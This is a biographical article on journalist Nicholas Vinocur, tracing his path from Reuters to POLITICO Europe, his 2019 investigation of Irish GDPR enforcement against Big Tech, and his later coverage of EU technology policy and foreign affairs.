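# Nicholas Vinocur: career from Reuters and Paris to technology editor and foreign affairs correspondent at POLITICO Europe

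## Reuters reporter and France correspondent, to 2018

Nicholas Vinocur, who also signs his work Nick Vinocur, is a journalist at POLITICO Europe, the Brussels-based edition of the American news organisation POLITICO. He was a reporter for the news agency Reuters before joining POLITICO Europe at its launch in April 2015 as its France correspondent. He later ran its technology coverage. He still described himself as editor at large on the social network Bluesky in early 2025, and by April 2026 he was chief foreign affairs correspondent for Europe.

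Vinocur studied in both France and the United States, according to Politico's *Nicholas Vinocur*, a staff profile archived in June 2022. He has a B.A. from Yale University, but published accounts don't give its subject or year. Talking Biz News, a site that follows job moves in business journalism, lists London, Stockholm and Paris as the cities he reported from for Reuters. It gives no dates for these postings, and no start date for his time at the agency has been found. Ahmed (2022) reports on the same site, in *Politico promotes Vinocur to editor at large*, that Vinocur worked at Thomson Reuters, the agency's parent company, until he joined POLITICO in April 2015.

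By October 2010 he was covering French politics. That month, South Africa's Mail & Guardian ran one of his Reuters reports, *Police clear refinery, French unions remain defiant* (2010). The newspaper's archive of French stories, *France*, gives the byline as "By Nick Vinocur and John Irish" and the date as 22 October 2010.

The subject was the wave of strikes against President Nicolas Sarkozy's pension reform, which would raise the minimum retirement age from 60 to 62 and the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. At dawn that Friday, police had broken a blockade at Grandpuits, the Total refinery that supplies fuel to the Paris area. Strikers scuffled with the police, and one person left on a stretcher. The refinery strikes had lasted 11 days, and the energy minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, said that the strikes and blockades of fuel depots had closed one in five of the country's petrol stations.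 The Senate was due to vote on the bill that evening, after the government used a special procedure to speed up the process.

Vinocur and Irish devoted much of the story to each side's strategy. Sarkozy wanted the bill passed quickly, hoping protest would fade once it was law. The six main unions had just called two more days of action and were counting on enough students and private-sector workers joining to force the government to back down, as mass demonstrations had done 15 years earlier. The reporters gave both estimates of turnout at that week's marches (about 3.5 million according to the unions, just over a million according to the government) and cited a poll in which 70% of the French backed the strikes. They also noted that France would still have one of the lowest retirement ages in Europe after the reform, and that Sarkozy's deficit cuts were far milder than those Britain had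 announced the same week. Five days later the Mail & Guardian carried a report by Catherine Bremer that Sarkozy was close to winning as the unrest waned.

A single story with a shared byline is weak evidence of how Vinocur worked, but it establishes a date and shows him covering contested legislation, including the protests, the parliament and the public finances, in a few hundred words. If Talking Biz News lists his postings in the order he held them, London and Stockholm came before this.

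In September 2014, POLITICO and the German publisher Axel Springer formed an equal joint venture to start a European edition, which Vinocur later left Reuters to join. In December the two companies bought European Voice, a Brussels publication on EU politics, according to the American journalism institute Poynter (2014). Its owner, Shéhérazade Semsar-de Boisséson, who had bought it from The Economist the year before, became managing director of the new business. Jim VandeHei, POLITICO's president and chief executive, told his staff that European Voice was a would-be competitor, and that buying it brought in journalists already working in Brussels and subscribers in the European Parliament. The partners also bought Dii, a Paris conference company.

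VandeHei planned to have a team of at least 70 by the launch. Matthew Kaminski, a member of the Wall Street Journal's editorial board who had covered European politics for 15 years, joined as executive editor to run the newsroom. Participants in the launch event in Brussels on 21 April 2015 included Donald Tusk, president of the European Council, and Martin Schulz, president of the European Parliament. The first printed issue came out two days later.

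Vinocur went on to work on three of POLITICO Europe's products. The general news report is free on the website and also filled a weekly newspaper in Brussels. Brussels Playbook is a free morning newsletter on EU politics, which Ryan Heath wrote for its first three years. Sponsors pay to have their names on it, and in March 2018 one was the European People's Party group, the centre-right bloc in the European Parliament. POLITICO Pro, which started in Europe in September 2015, sells specialist policy news to professionals, with separate services for fields such as energy, trade, health and technology. In 2018 a subscription cost at least €7,000 a year, and paid subscriptions brought in nearly half of POLITICO Europe's revenue. Most of the rest came from advertising and event sponsors. The free journalism made POLITICO known among people who work in and around the EU institutions, and some of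 them, or their employers, paid for Pro's detailed coverage of the laws that affected them.

A correspondent in France would have worked mainly on the general news side. The post followed from the original plan, in which VandeHei promised coverage of the EU and "the continent's most powerful nations". Talking Biz News counts Vinocur among the founding journalists, along with Florian Eder, who came from the German newspaper Die Welt and later took over Brussels Playbook. POLITICO did not expand into France until 2020, under Marion Solletty, so Vinocur covered the country for an English-language publication based in Brussels, whose readers followed French politics largely for its effect on the rest of Europe.

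He held the post until about 2018, a period that included the 2017 presidential election, which Emmanuel Macron won. Ahmed and Talking Biz News both mention the job, but neither names any stories he wrote in it or explains why he moved to technology coverage. Neither account suggests that French technology policy drew him to the subject, though it may have. His documented experience before the move was in national politics, going back at least to the pension strikes.

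## Technology editor and the coverage of EU privacy and AI policy

Vinocur was POLITICO's technology editor by 18 March 2019, when the company opened an AI summit in Brussels. The event listing on Qwoted, a website that connects reporters with experts, includes him under that title among the moderators. He probably moved from French politics to technology in mid-2018. His investigation of Ireland's privacy regulator, *How Big Tech's Cozy Relationship with Ireland Threatens Data Privacy* (2019), appeared on 24 April 2019 after ten months of reporting, so he must have started it around June 2018. He may still have been France correspondent then. Ahmed lists the technology post without a date, and no announcement of the appointment has turned up.

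As technology editor, Vinocur coordinated the journalists who covered European technology politics and policy, according to POLITICO's staff profile. In spring 2019, POLITICO's specialists included Mark Scott, its chief technology correspondent, and Janosch Delcker, who covered AI. Vincent Manancourt, previously deputy editor of the trade publication Global Data Review, joined the team that December to cover data protection, as Ahmed reported in *Manancourt joins Politico tech team* (2019). Vinocur continued to report while editing, and the Ireland investigation is his best-documented work as technology editor.

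### The lead-regulator rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since May 2018, applies in every member state, but national authorities enforce it. To spare companies from answering to all these authorities, legislators created a "one-stop shop", in which one authority, the lead regulator, handles a company's cross-border cases.

Someone who objects to a company's use of personal data can complain to the data protection authority in their own country. If the case crosses borders, that authority refers it to the lead regulator, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment. The main establishment is usually the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides how and why to use the data. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks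 to object. If the lead regulator rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding vote. The lead regulator then issues the final decision. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission was the lead regulator for Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter because all four had their European headquarters there. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, the campaign group founded by Austrian privacy lawyer Max Schrems, complained about Facebook to the Austrian authority. The case went to Ireland, according to The Markup's *Will Europe's Privacy Bill of Rights Ever Truly Be Enforced?* (2023). Others complained directly to the Irish commission. Fortune (2018) reported that privacy researcher Michael Veale had done so in August 2018 over Twitter's tracking of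 the links people click.

Companies choose where to put their headquarters, so the rule also gives them some choice of regulator. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of tracking in mobile apps, describes this as an incentive to settle in countries where enforcement is relatively lax. Under Article 66 of the law, authorities elsewhere can step in only in exceptional circumstances, and their emergency measures last no more than three months. Hamburg's authority did this in 2021 over Facebook's plans for WhatsApp users' data. On its blog, Private Internet Access, which sells privacy software, called the step unusual.

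### The Ireland investigation

Vinocur's main finding was that Ireland had not yet taken enforcement action against any big technology company almost a year after the GDPR took effect. He called this a significant loophole in the new rules. He also wrote that privacy experts and regulators in other countries doubted Ireland's commitment to dealing with several current problems. Facebook had brought facial recognition back to Europe and was sharing data with WhatsApp, which it owned, and Google was sharing information across its growing number of services.

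In a question-and-answer session that Politico held on Reddit when the article came out, he explained how the project began. Soon after the GDPR took effect, he and his colleagues wanted to know how the law would work in practice and whether it would be a serious problem for companies like Facebook. That led them to Ireland, a country of fewer than 5 million people where, by his estimate, the technology industry made up 10% of GDP. He asked whether the Irish regulator was ready to take strict measures against companies the economy relied on, and concluded that it probably wasn't. He also asked whether it was fully independent, had enough power and was acting in the interests of some 500 million Europeans, and his answer was a firm no.

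The article drew on interviews with scores of privacy experts, academics and regulators in other countries, according to The Mac Observer's *Ireland Hinders the World on Data Privacy*. Many of them worried about the lead-regulator rule, the one provision the technology companies had won during years of negotiation over the law. Schrems, who had been pursuing Facebook in Ireland since 2011, thought the Irish approach hadn't changed since 2012.

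The Mac Observer also cited the article's figure of 1,928 complaints of privacy violations in Ireland between May 2018 and January 2019, none of which had led to action. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total doesn't count complaints against the big technology companies separately, and "no action" could include cases the regulator was still investigating. Eight months is also a short time to finish a case against a large company under an untested law.

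Of the earlier events Vinocur drew on, Ireland's 2011 audit of Facebook surprised him most. He described it as the most thorough examination of the company's privacy practices up to that time. The Irish regulator told Facebook to better screen the outside apps that used its data, and less than a year later gave the company what Vinocur called "basically a clean bill of health". In 2014 an app by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected the Facebook data that later reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and caused an international scandal.

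A reader on Reddit asked whether Facebook could have prevented this by closing off such access in 2011 or 2012. Vinocur replied that Facebook claimed to have followed the regulator's recommendation, and to have cut off Kogan's app in 2014 on its own initiative. He thought it plausible that private talks with the Irish regulator had led to the cut-off, but called this his analysis and not part of his reporting. Helen Dixon, the Irish data protection commissioner, had told the Irish parliament in 2017 that her office was still working with Facebook on an "iterative" basis. If Vinocur was right, the Irish preference for consultation had produced at least one result, though too late to stop Kogan.

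Much of the article concerned Ireland's ties to the companies. Irish governments had attracted them with low taxes, open access to top officials and help finding money for new headquarters. Vinocur told readers on Reddit that some companies had implicitly threatened to withdraw investment, and that Gary Davis, who oversaw the Facebook audit, now worked for Apple. He saw a pattern in which the regulator accommodated corporate interests, avoided disruptive enforcement and preferred "engagement" with companies. These facts establish a motive for leniency, but they don't prove that the regulator dropped or softened any particular case because of it.

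In his answers, Vinocur also gave a more ordinary explanation, a lack of money and staff. The Irish authority had around 180 employees, nearly as many as the French one, but he thought it might need 500 or even 1,000 given the size of the companies it was responsible for. Any large fine would end up in Ireland's expensive courts, where a company could keep appealing for years, and until recently a cap on the regulator's budget had effectively ruled out such cases. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), a legal study of online advertising, gives both explanations for weak enforcement, an understaffed Irish regulator and an alleged preference for a light touch. Ireland could fix a staff shortage by spending more, but if economic dependence was the main problem, other countries would have reason to take the cases away from Dublin.

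Dixon said in her defence that the work was under way. According to PogoWasRight, a privacy blog, Vinocur acknowledged in the article that Dixon had opened numerous investigations. One was the Twitter inquiry, which had begun the previous October after Veale's complaint. The blogger, who had recently heard Dixon speak at a conference and talked with her the next day, found her committed to data protection and keen to hear from privacy advocates as well as companies, and expected her to issue her first big fine. The Irish regulator attributed its disagreements with Germany and France to "cultural differences", which Vinocur found hard to accept from an authority responsible for people across the whole EU.

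The most awkward objection to the article came from one of Vinocur's own sources, Daragh O Brien, a regular critic of the Irish regulator. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the article on his blog on 2 May in *Why Isn't GDPR Being Enforced?* (2019), and added a note on 13 May saying that O Brien believed it had misquoted him and wasn't entirely fair. Schneier didn't say which quotation was at issue or what O Brien considered unfair, so the complaint is hard to assess. It carries some weight because O Brien had no obvious reason to protect the regulator. It doesn't change the article's main finding, since Dixon had not completed a case against a big technology company.

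The article also reached readers through *No GDPR Action Against Any Big Tech Firms* (2019) on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, and through MediaWell, a research service of the American Social Science Research Council. All of this attention came from a small group of privacy and technology specialists. Vinocur thought most European politicians hadn't yet connected their anger at Facebook with Ireland's role. He hoped the approaching end of Dixon's term would start a public debate and perhaps bring in a commissioner with a background in investigations or law enforcement. The Irish government gave Dixon a second term instead, and she stayed until 2024.

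### Irish enforcement after 2019

Later in 2019, the Irish regulator postponed a draft decision, planned for that December, on whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Meyer (2019), in *Europe's First Big Privacy Crackdown on Big Tech Is Being Delayed*, attributed the delay to WhatsApp's lawyers, which fits Vinocur's point about how hard it is for a small authority to take on a rich company.

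POLITICO returned to the subject in December 2019 with *‘We have a huge problem’*, in which a spokesperson for Hamburg's data protection authority complained about the enforcement of cross-border cases. Neither Ireland nor Luxembourg, where other large American companies have their European headquarters, had finished a major investigation of a US company. Dixon blamed the complexity of a new law. "It's going to take as long as it takes to do it properly," she said, according to an extract in IAPP's *Concerns linger over lack of GDPR enforcement*. The article resembles Vinocur's investigation in theme and argument, but the surviving extracts and summaries have no byline, so attributing it to him would be a guess.

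The only GDPR fine on an American technology giant by then was the €50 million that France's regulator had imposed on Google in January 2019, as MediaPost's *GDPR Is Not Being Enforced, Regulators Say* noted. The regulator could act because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about users' data, so the one-stop shop, the system Vinocur was criticising, didn't apply.

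Shortly before the GDPR's second anniversary, Johannes Caspar, the head of Hamburg's data protection authority, told POLITICO that "the whole system doesn't work", according to PYMNTS, a business news site. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called Ireland the bottleneck of GDPR enforcement against big technology companies because it had failed to resolve most of the major cases. In June 2022 Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EU's own data protection authority, proposed that EU bodies take over the big cross-border cases, according to PYMNTS's *EU Privacy Watchdog Wants to Take Major Big Tech Cases*.

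By then the claim that Ireland had taken no action was out of date. The Irish commission fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020, its first penalty on a big technology company in a cross-border case, and WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. In January 2023 it fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €390 million in the cases that began with noyb's complaints on the GDPR's first day. It fined Meta a record €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in May 2025 over data transfers to China.

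These fines show that Ireland was willing to punish the companies, but in three cases the regulator took a tougher line only after the European Data Protection Board intervened. It had proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million before the board's intervention led it to raise the amount. In the noyb case, it had accepted Meta's argument that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, until the board overruled it. In the data transfer case, it had proposed no fine, and the board ordered one. The record up to 2023 therefore supports Vinocur's view that the Irish regulator tended to be lenient. The other authorities did not object to TikTok's fine, however, which suggests that this had at least partly changed.

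He was less accurate about the board. On Reddit he described it as a consultative body and "not really an authority", and he named Giovanni Buttarelli as its head. Andrea Jelinek chaired the board, and Buttarelli ran a separate EU authority. The board had not yet used its power to settle disputes, so calling it consultative was an understandable mistake, but it led him to underrate the part of the system that later did most to correct Irish decisions.

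The EU has kept the lead-regulator rule and tried to make it work faster. A regulation on GDPR procedure, in force since January 2026 and applicable from April 2027, gives authorities 15 months for most cross-border investigations and up to 12 more for complex ones. For newer laws on digital platforms, legislators put the European Commission in charge of enforcement against the largest companies, so that Ireland is no longer a "single point of failure", in the words of *Priorities for more effective tech regulation* (2023). Those companies must also help pay for supervision.

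Doubts about the Irish regulator's independence have also continued. In October 2025 POLITICO reported that a corporate lawyer with close ties to technology companies had played a pivotal role in choosing Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of Ireland's data protection commissioners. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Lawyer Involved in Selection of Former Facebook Lobbyist* (2025) summarises the story. In 2019 Vinocur had pointed to movement in the opposite direction, from the regulator to companies.

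### Coverage of AI policy

POLITICO was already covering AI when Vinocur took over its technology team. In March 2018, the company started an AI forum with the consultancy Accenture as founding partner and held its first AI summit in Brussels, where the speakers included the EU research commissioner, Carlos Moedas (Politico, 2018). Vinocur was a moderator at the March 2019 summit, which took place while the Commission was preparing ethical guidelines for AI. Two commissioners and the French digital minister were on the programme, and the sponsors included Intel and Huawei. The listing does not specify which sessions he moderated.

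His team's work on privacy was closely related to the next big story, AI regulation. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, both called for a "GDPR for AI", according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of how EU rules might spread to other countries. The Commission's first plans, set out in a white paper in February 2020, proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The white paper also opened a public debate on facial recognition in public places.

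POLITICO planned another AI summit for 16 and 17 March 2020, according to NGI, an EU internet programme. It also published a special report, *The AI Issue*, apparently in the same month. One article argued that Europe's strategy depended on companies sharing their data, which would be hard to achieve. Another reported that Brussels was considering letting police forces search ID photos across the EU with facial recognition. A third described AI as decades away from mimicking human decision-making, a forecast that soon looked too cautious. The contents page has no bylines, but Vinocur probably helped plan or edit the issue, given his job as technology editor.

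The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU law regulating artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The proposal would ban a few uses and impose requirements on "high-risk" systems, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU market. Companies would also have to tell people when they were dealing with certain systems, such as chatbots. The proposal did not class general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many products, as high-risk, although Siegmann and Anderljung expected amendments might add rules for them. Vinocur moved to a broader editing job in 2021, so he led the technology team for most of the Act's preparation but may have left before the proposal came out.

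The reporters most closely associated with this coverage are Delcker and Melissa Heikkilä, who later wrote POLITICO's newsletter AI: Decoded. No article on AI policy with Vinocur's byline has been found from his years as technology editor.

Vinocur discussed data privacy law in two answers during a Reddit session in April 2019. Asked about its biggest problem, he chose the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. He pointed to China's treatment of the Uighurs and warned that something similar was coming to Europe and the United States. The United States already had a database of travellers' biometric data and Europe was developing one, and he feared what governments could do if they combined their surveillance powers with Facebook's huge photo collection. He believed that no law stopped authorities from collecting such data. This was an overstatement for Europe, where the GDPR and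 a companion directive on policing already restricted its use. He suggested a specific law that would force authorities and companies to delete biometric data after a set time. Two years later, the Commission instead proposed restricting the use of the technology itself, with a ban, subject to exceptions, on live facial recognition by police in public places.

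## Policy editor, editor at large and foreign affairs correspondent, from 2021

Vinocur moved out of technology coverage while POLITICO Europe was changing editors. Its editor-in-chief, Stephen Brown, died in March 2021, and founding editor John Harris filled in until the company hired Jamil Anderlini, the Asia editor of the Financial Times. Anderlini was due to start that autumn and run a newsroom of about 100 people, according to *Politico Europe Names Jamil Anderlini Editor-in-Chief* (2021), a notice from the media trade association FIPP. The company had recently launched new products on technology and on relations between China and the EU, and was investing heavily in POLITICO Pro.

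Anderlini put seven editors in charge of the newsroom's daily work, including Vinocur as policy editor, and all seven reported to Anderlini. Kate Day, who had run the UK coverage, became deputy editor-in-chief. Laura Greenhalgh was to be managing editor, Christian Oliver news editor and Andrew Gray politics editor, while Marion Solletty took France and Florian Eder took Germany. Five associate editors joined the seven for major strategic decisions. One of them, Jan Cienski, kept control of the energy, sustainability and mobility teams, so some of the policy coverage already had its own senior editor. Talking Biz News does not explain how Cienski and Vinocur would divide the work.

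### Policy editor and editor of POLITICO Pro

Anderlini announced the team on a Tuesday, probably in early 2022. The announcement came after he took over in autumn 2021 and no later than Day's promotion. Press Gazette's *Politico names new UK editor* (16 May 2022) reported that Jack Blanchard was succeeding Day in the UK job and that she had become deputy editor-in-chief "earlier this year". Because the appointments were to take effect in stages over several months, the announcement could date from the end of 2021.

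Vinocur rarely appears as "policy editor" after that. The Qwoted (2022) listing for POLITICO's AI and technology summit in Brussels on 21 April 2022 gives his title as "Editor, POLITICO Pro". His staff page had the same title that June and listed him as in charge of the policy output and the Pro teams. When he left the job in November, the Pro post was the only editing job Ahmed mentioned since his time on the technology desk.

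The two titles therefore probably belonged to one post. None of the other 11 editors in Anderlini's announcement was responsible for Pro. The start date is less certain, because Vinocur had moved to a broader editing job in 2021 and so may already have been running Pro when Anderlini arrived. If so, the announcement gave him a new title and a seat on the leadership team for the same work. Talking Biz News gives the current jobs of several of the other editors, but for Vinocur it mentions only his earlier work in France and at Reuters.

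Vinocur now oversaw several fields besides technology, but he still took part in POLITICO's technology events. He was one of nine moderators at the April 2022 summit, alongside Mark Scott and Vincent Manancourt from his old team, though it is unknown which sessions he moderated. The AI Act had been going through the EU institutions for a year, and the summit's organisers described a debate between people who feared it would stifle innovation and others who thought it did too little to prevent high-risk or unethical uses of AI. The speakers included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. Others came from Google and IBM, two of the three main sponsors, and from campaign groups such as European Digital Rights.

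### Editor at large and Brussels Playbook

On 17 November 2022 Ahmed reported that POLITICO had appointed Vinocur editor at large. He would cover major political and policy topics with colleagues in Brussels, elsewhere in Europe and across the Atlantic, writing news and longer analysis. Ahmed's headline called this a promotion, though he was giving up the Pro teams to return to full-time writing. He had worked in editing roles since about 2018, and no explanation for the change has emerged.

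He also began writing the Friday edition of Brussels Playbook, joining Jakob Hanke Vela. The newsletter, which had passed 100,000 subscribers under Eder, gave Vinocur a much larger audience than Pro could. He had moved to the Monday edition by February 2025, according to his Bluesky profile (Vinocur, 2025), but the exact date is unknown.

By April 2023 Aoife White led the technology team, and she was listed as tech editor at POLITICO's technology summit that month. Vinocur took part as editor at large. He may have moderated again, as POLITICO journalists usually do, but the Qwoted (2023) listing groups journalists and guests together as "speakers". The guests included Helen Dixon, the Irish data protection commissioner whose record he had investigated in 2019, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who had since proposed moving the biggest privacy cases to EU level. There is no record of whether Vinocur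 shared a stage with either of them.

No signed article, interview or Playbook edition on AI by Vinocur from 2023 to 2026 has turned up. He probably did mention the subject, since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, while he was writing a weekly edition of Playbook.

### US pressure on EU technology law

His clearest comment on technology law from these years is a Bluesky post of 16 February 2025. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had just finished his first trip abroad, to Paris and the Munich Security Conference, during which he attacked European technology regulation. Vinocur wrote that Europe was "stuck with its tech rules" and named four of them: the GDPR, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (which covers illegal and harmful content on online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power).

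In the post, Vinocur reported that an unnamed person, who he said had written one of the laws, admitted that the rules had become a major irritant to the Americans but said that withdrawing them would be "suicide". Vinocur also wrote that enforcement looked unlikely and that the laws might end up as "lettre morte", a dead letter. It is unclear how much of this assessment was his own and how much came from his source. He didn't say whether he thought the laws were good.

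He was responding to another post, which predicted that President Trump would demand that European governments relax their technology rules for American platforms in return for a seat at the talks on Ukraine, American military protection and no tariff war. The reasoning is close to that of Vinocur's Ireland investigation, in which he doubted that a country would be strict with companies its economy relied on. In 2025 the whole EU depended on the United States, for security as well as trade.

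Later that day he also reposted a POLITICO article on Vance's "week of waging war on EU tech law". He added no comment, so the repost does not indicate his opinion.

The prediction about enforcement was at least partly wrong. The Commission later fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, even though the White House had warned of retaliation and the House Judiciary Committee had complained that EU laws discriminated against American firms. But Encompass' *Can European tech regulation survive Trump 2.0* points out that both cases began before Trump's re-election, so the Commission had to either finish them or back down in public. The fines are therefore weak evidence that it would start similar cases. Ireland's fine on TikTok that May doesn't settle the question either, because TikTok was Chinese-owned and Washington had less reason to defend it.

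The EU began to loosen its AI rules without abandoning them. Just after the Paris summit, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It was also moving to simplify compliance with the AI Act, partly to appease the Americans and partly to help European companies compete, according to *From AI to Digital Tax, Europe and US Clash on Tech*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CEPA. Vinocur's post had considered only withdrawal and non-enforcement, not a partial loosening of the rules.

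### Chief foreign affairs correspondent

By then many of Vinocur's posts were about foreign policy. In November 2024 he wrote that EU foreign ministers were unimpressed by a phone call between the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and Vladimir Putin. He added that Josep Borrell, the EU's top diplomat, had answered "I don't think so" when asked if he would speak to Putin himself. On the morning of his post about technology law, he also shared, with the comment "Incredible", a Financial Times report that Washington had sent European governments a questionnaire about their willingness to protect Ukraine after the war.

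Vinocur still called himself editor at large in February 2025. By April 2026 foreign affairs had become his official post, and the programme of the Delphi Economic Forum, an annual conference in Greece, listed him as Politico's "Chief Foreign Affairs Correspondent, Europe". No announcement of the appointment has turned up. POLITICO announced new European leaders on 3 September 2025, but nothing connects his change of title to that reshuffle. Anderlini has left the newsroom and now runs POLITICO's European business as regional director, according to Santander's *Jamil Anderlini*.

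Vinocur had two sessions at Delphi on Friday 24 April, both in a series on the state of the world. The first was about European security from the Mediterranean to the Black Sea, and the second was about a set of Franco-German papers addressed to the two governments. He was still a co-author of Brussels Playbook, and his profile described his subject as EU and international affairs. That profile is the latest record of his title, so it is unconfirmed whether he still held the post at the end of 2026.
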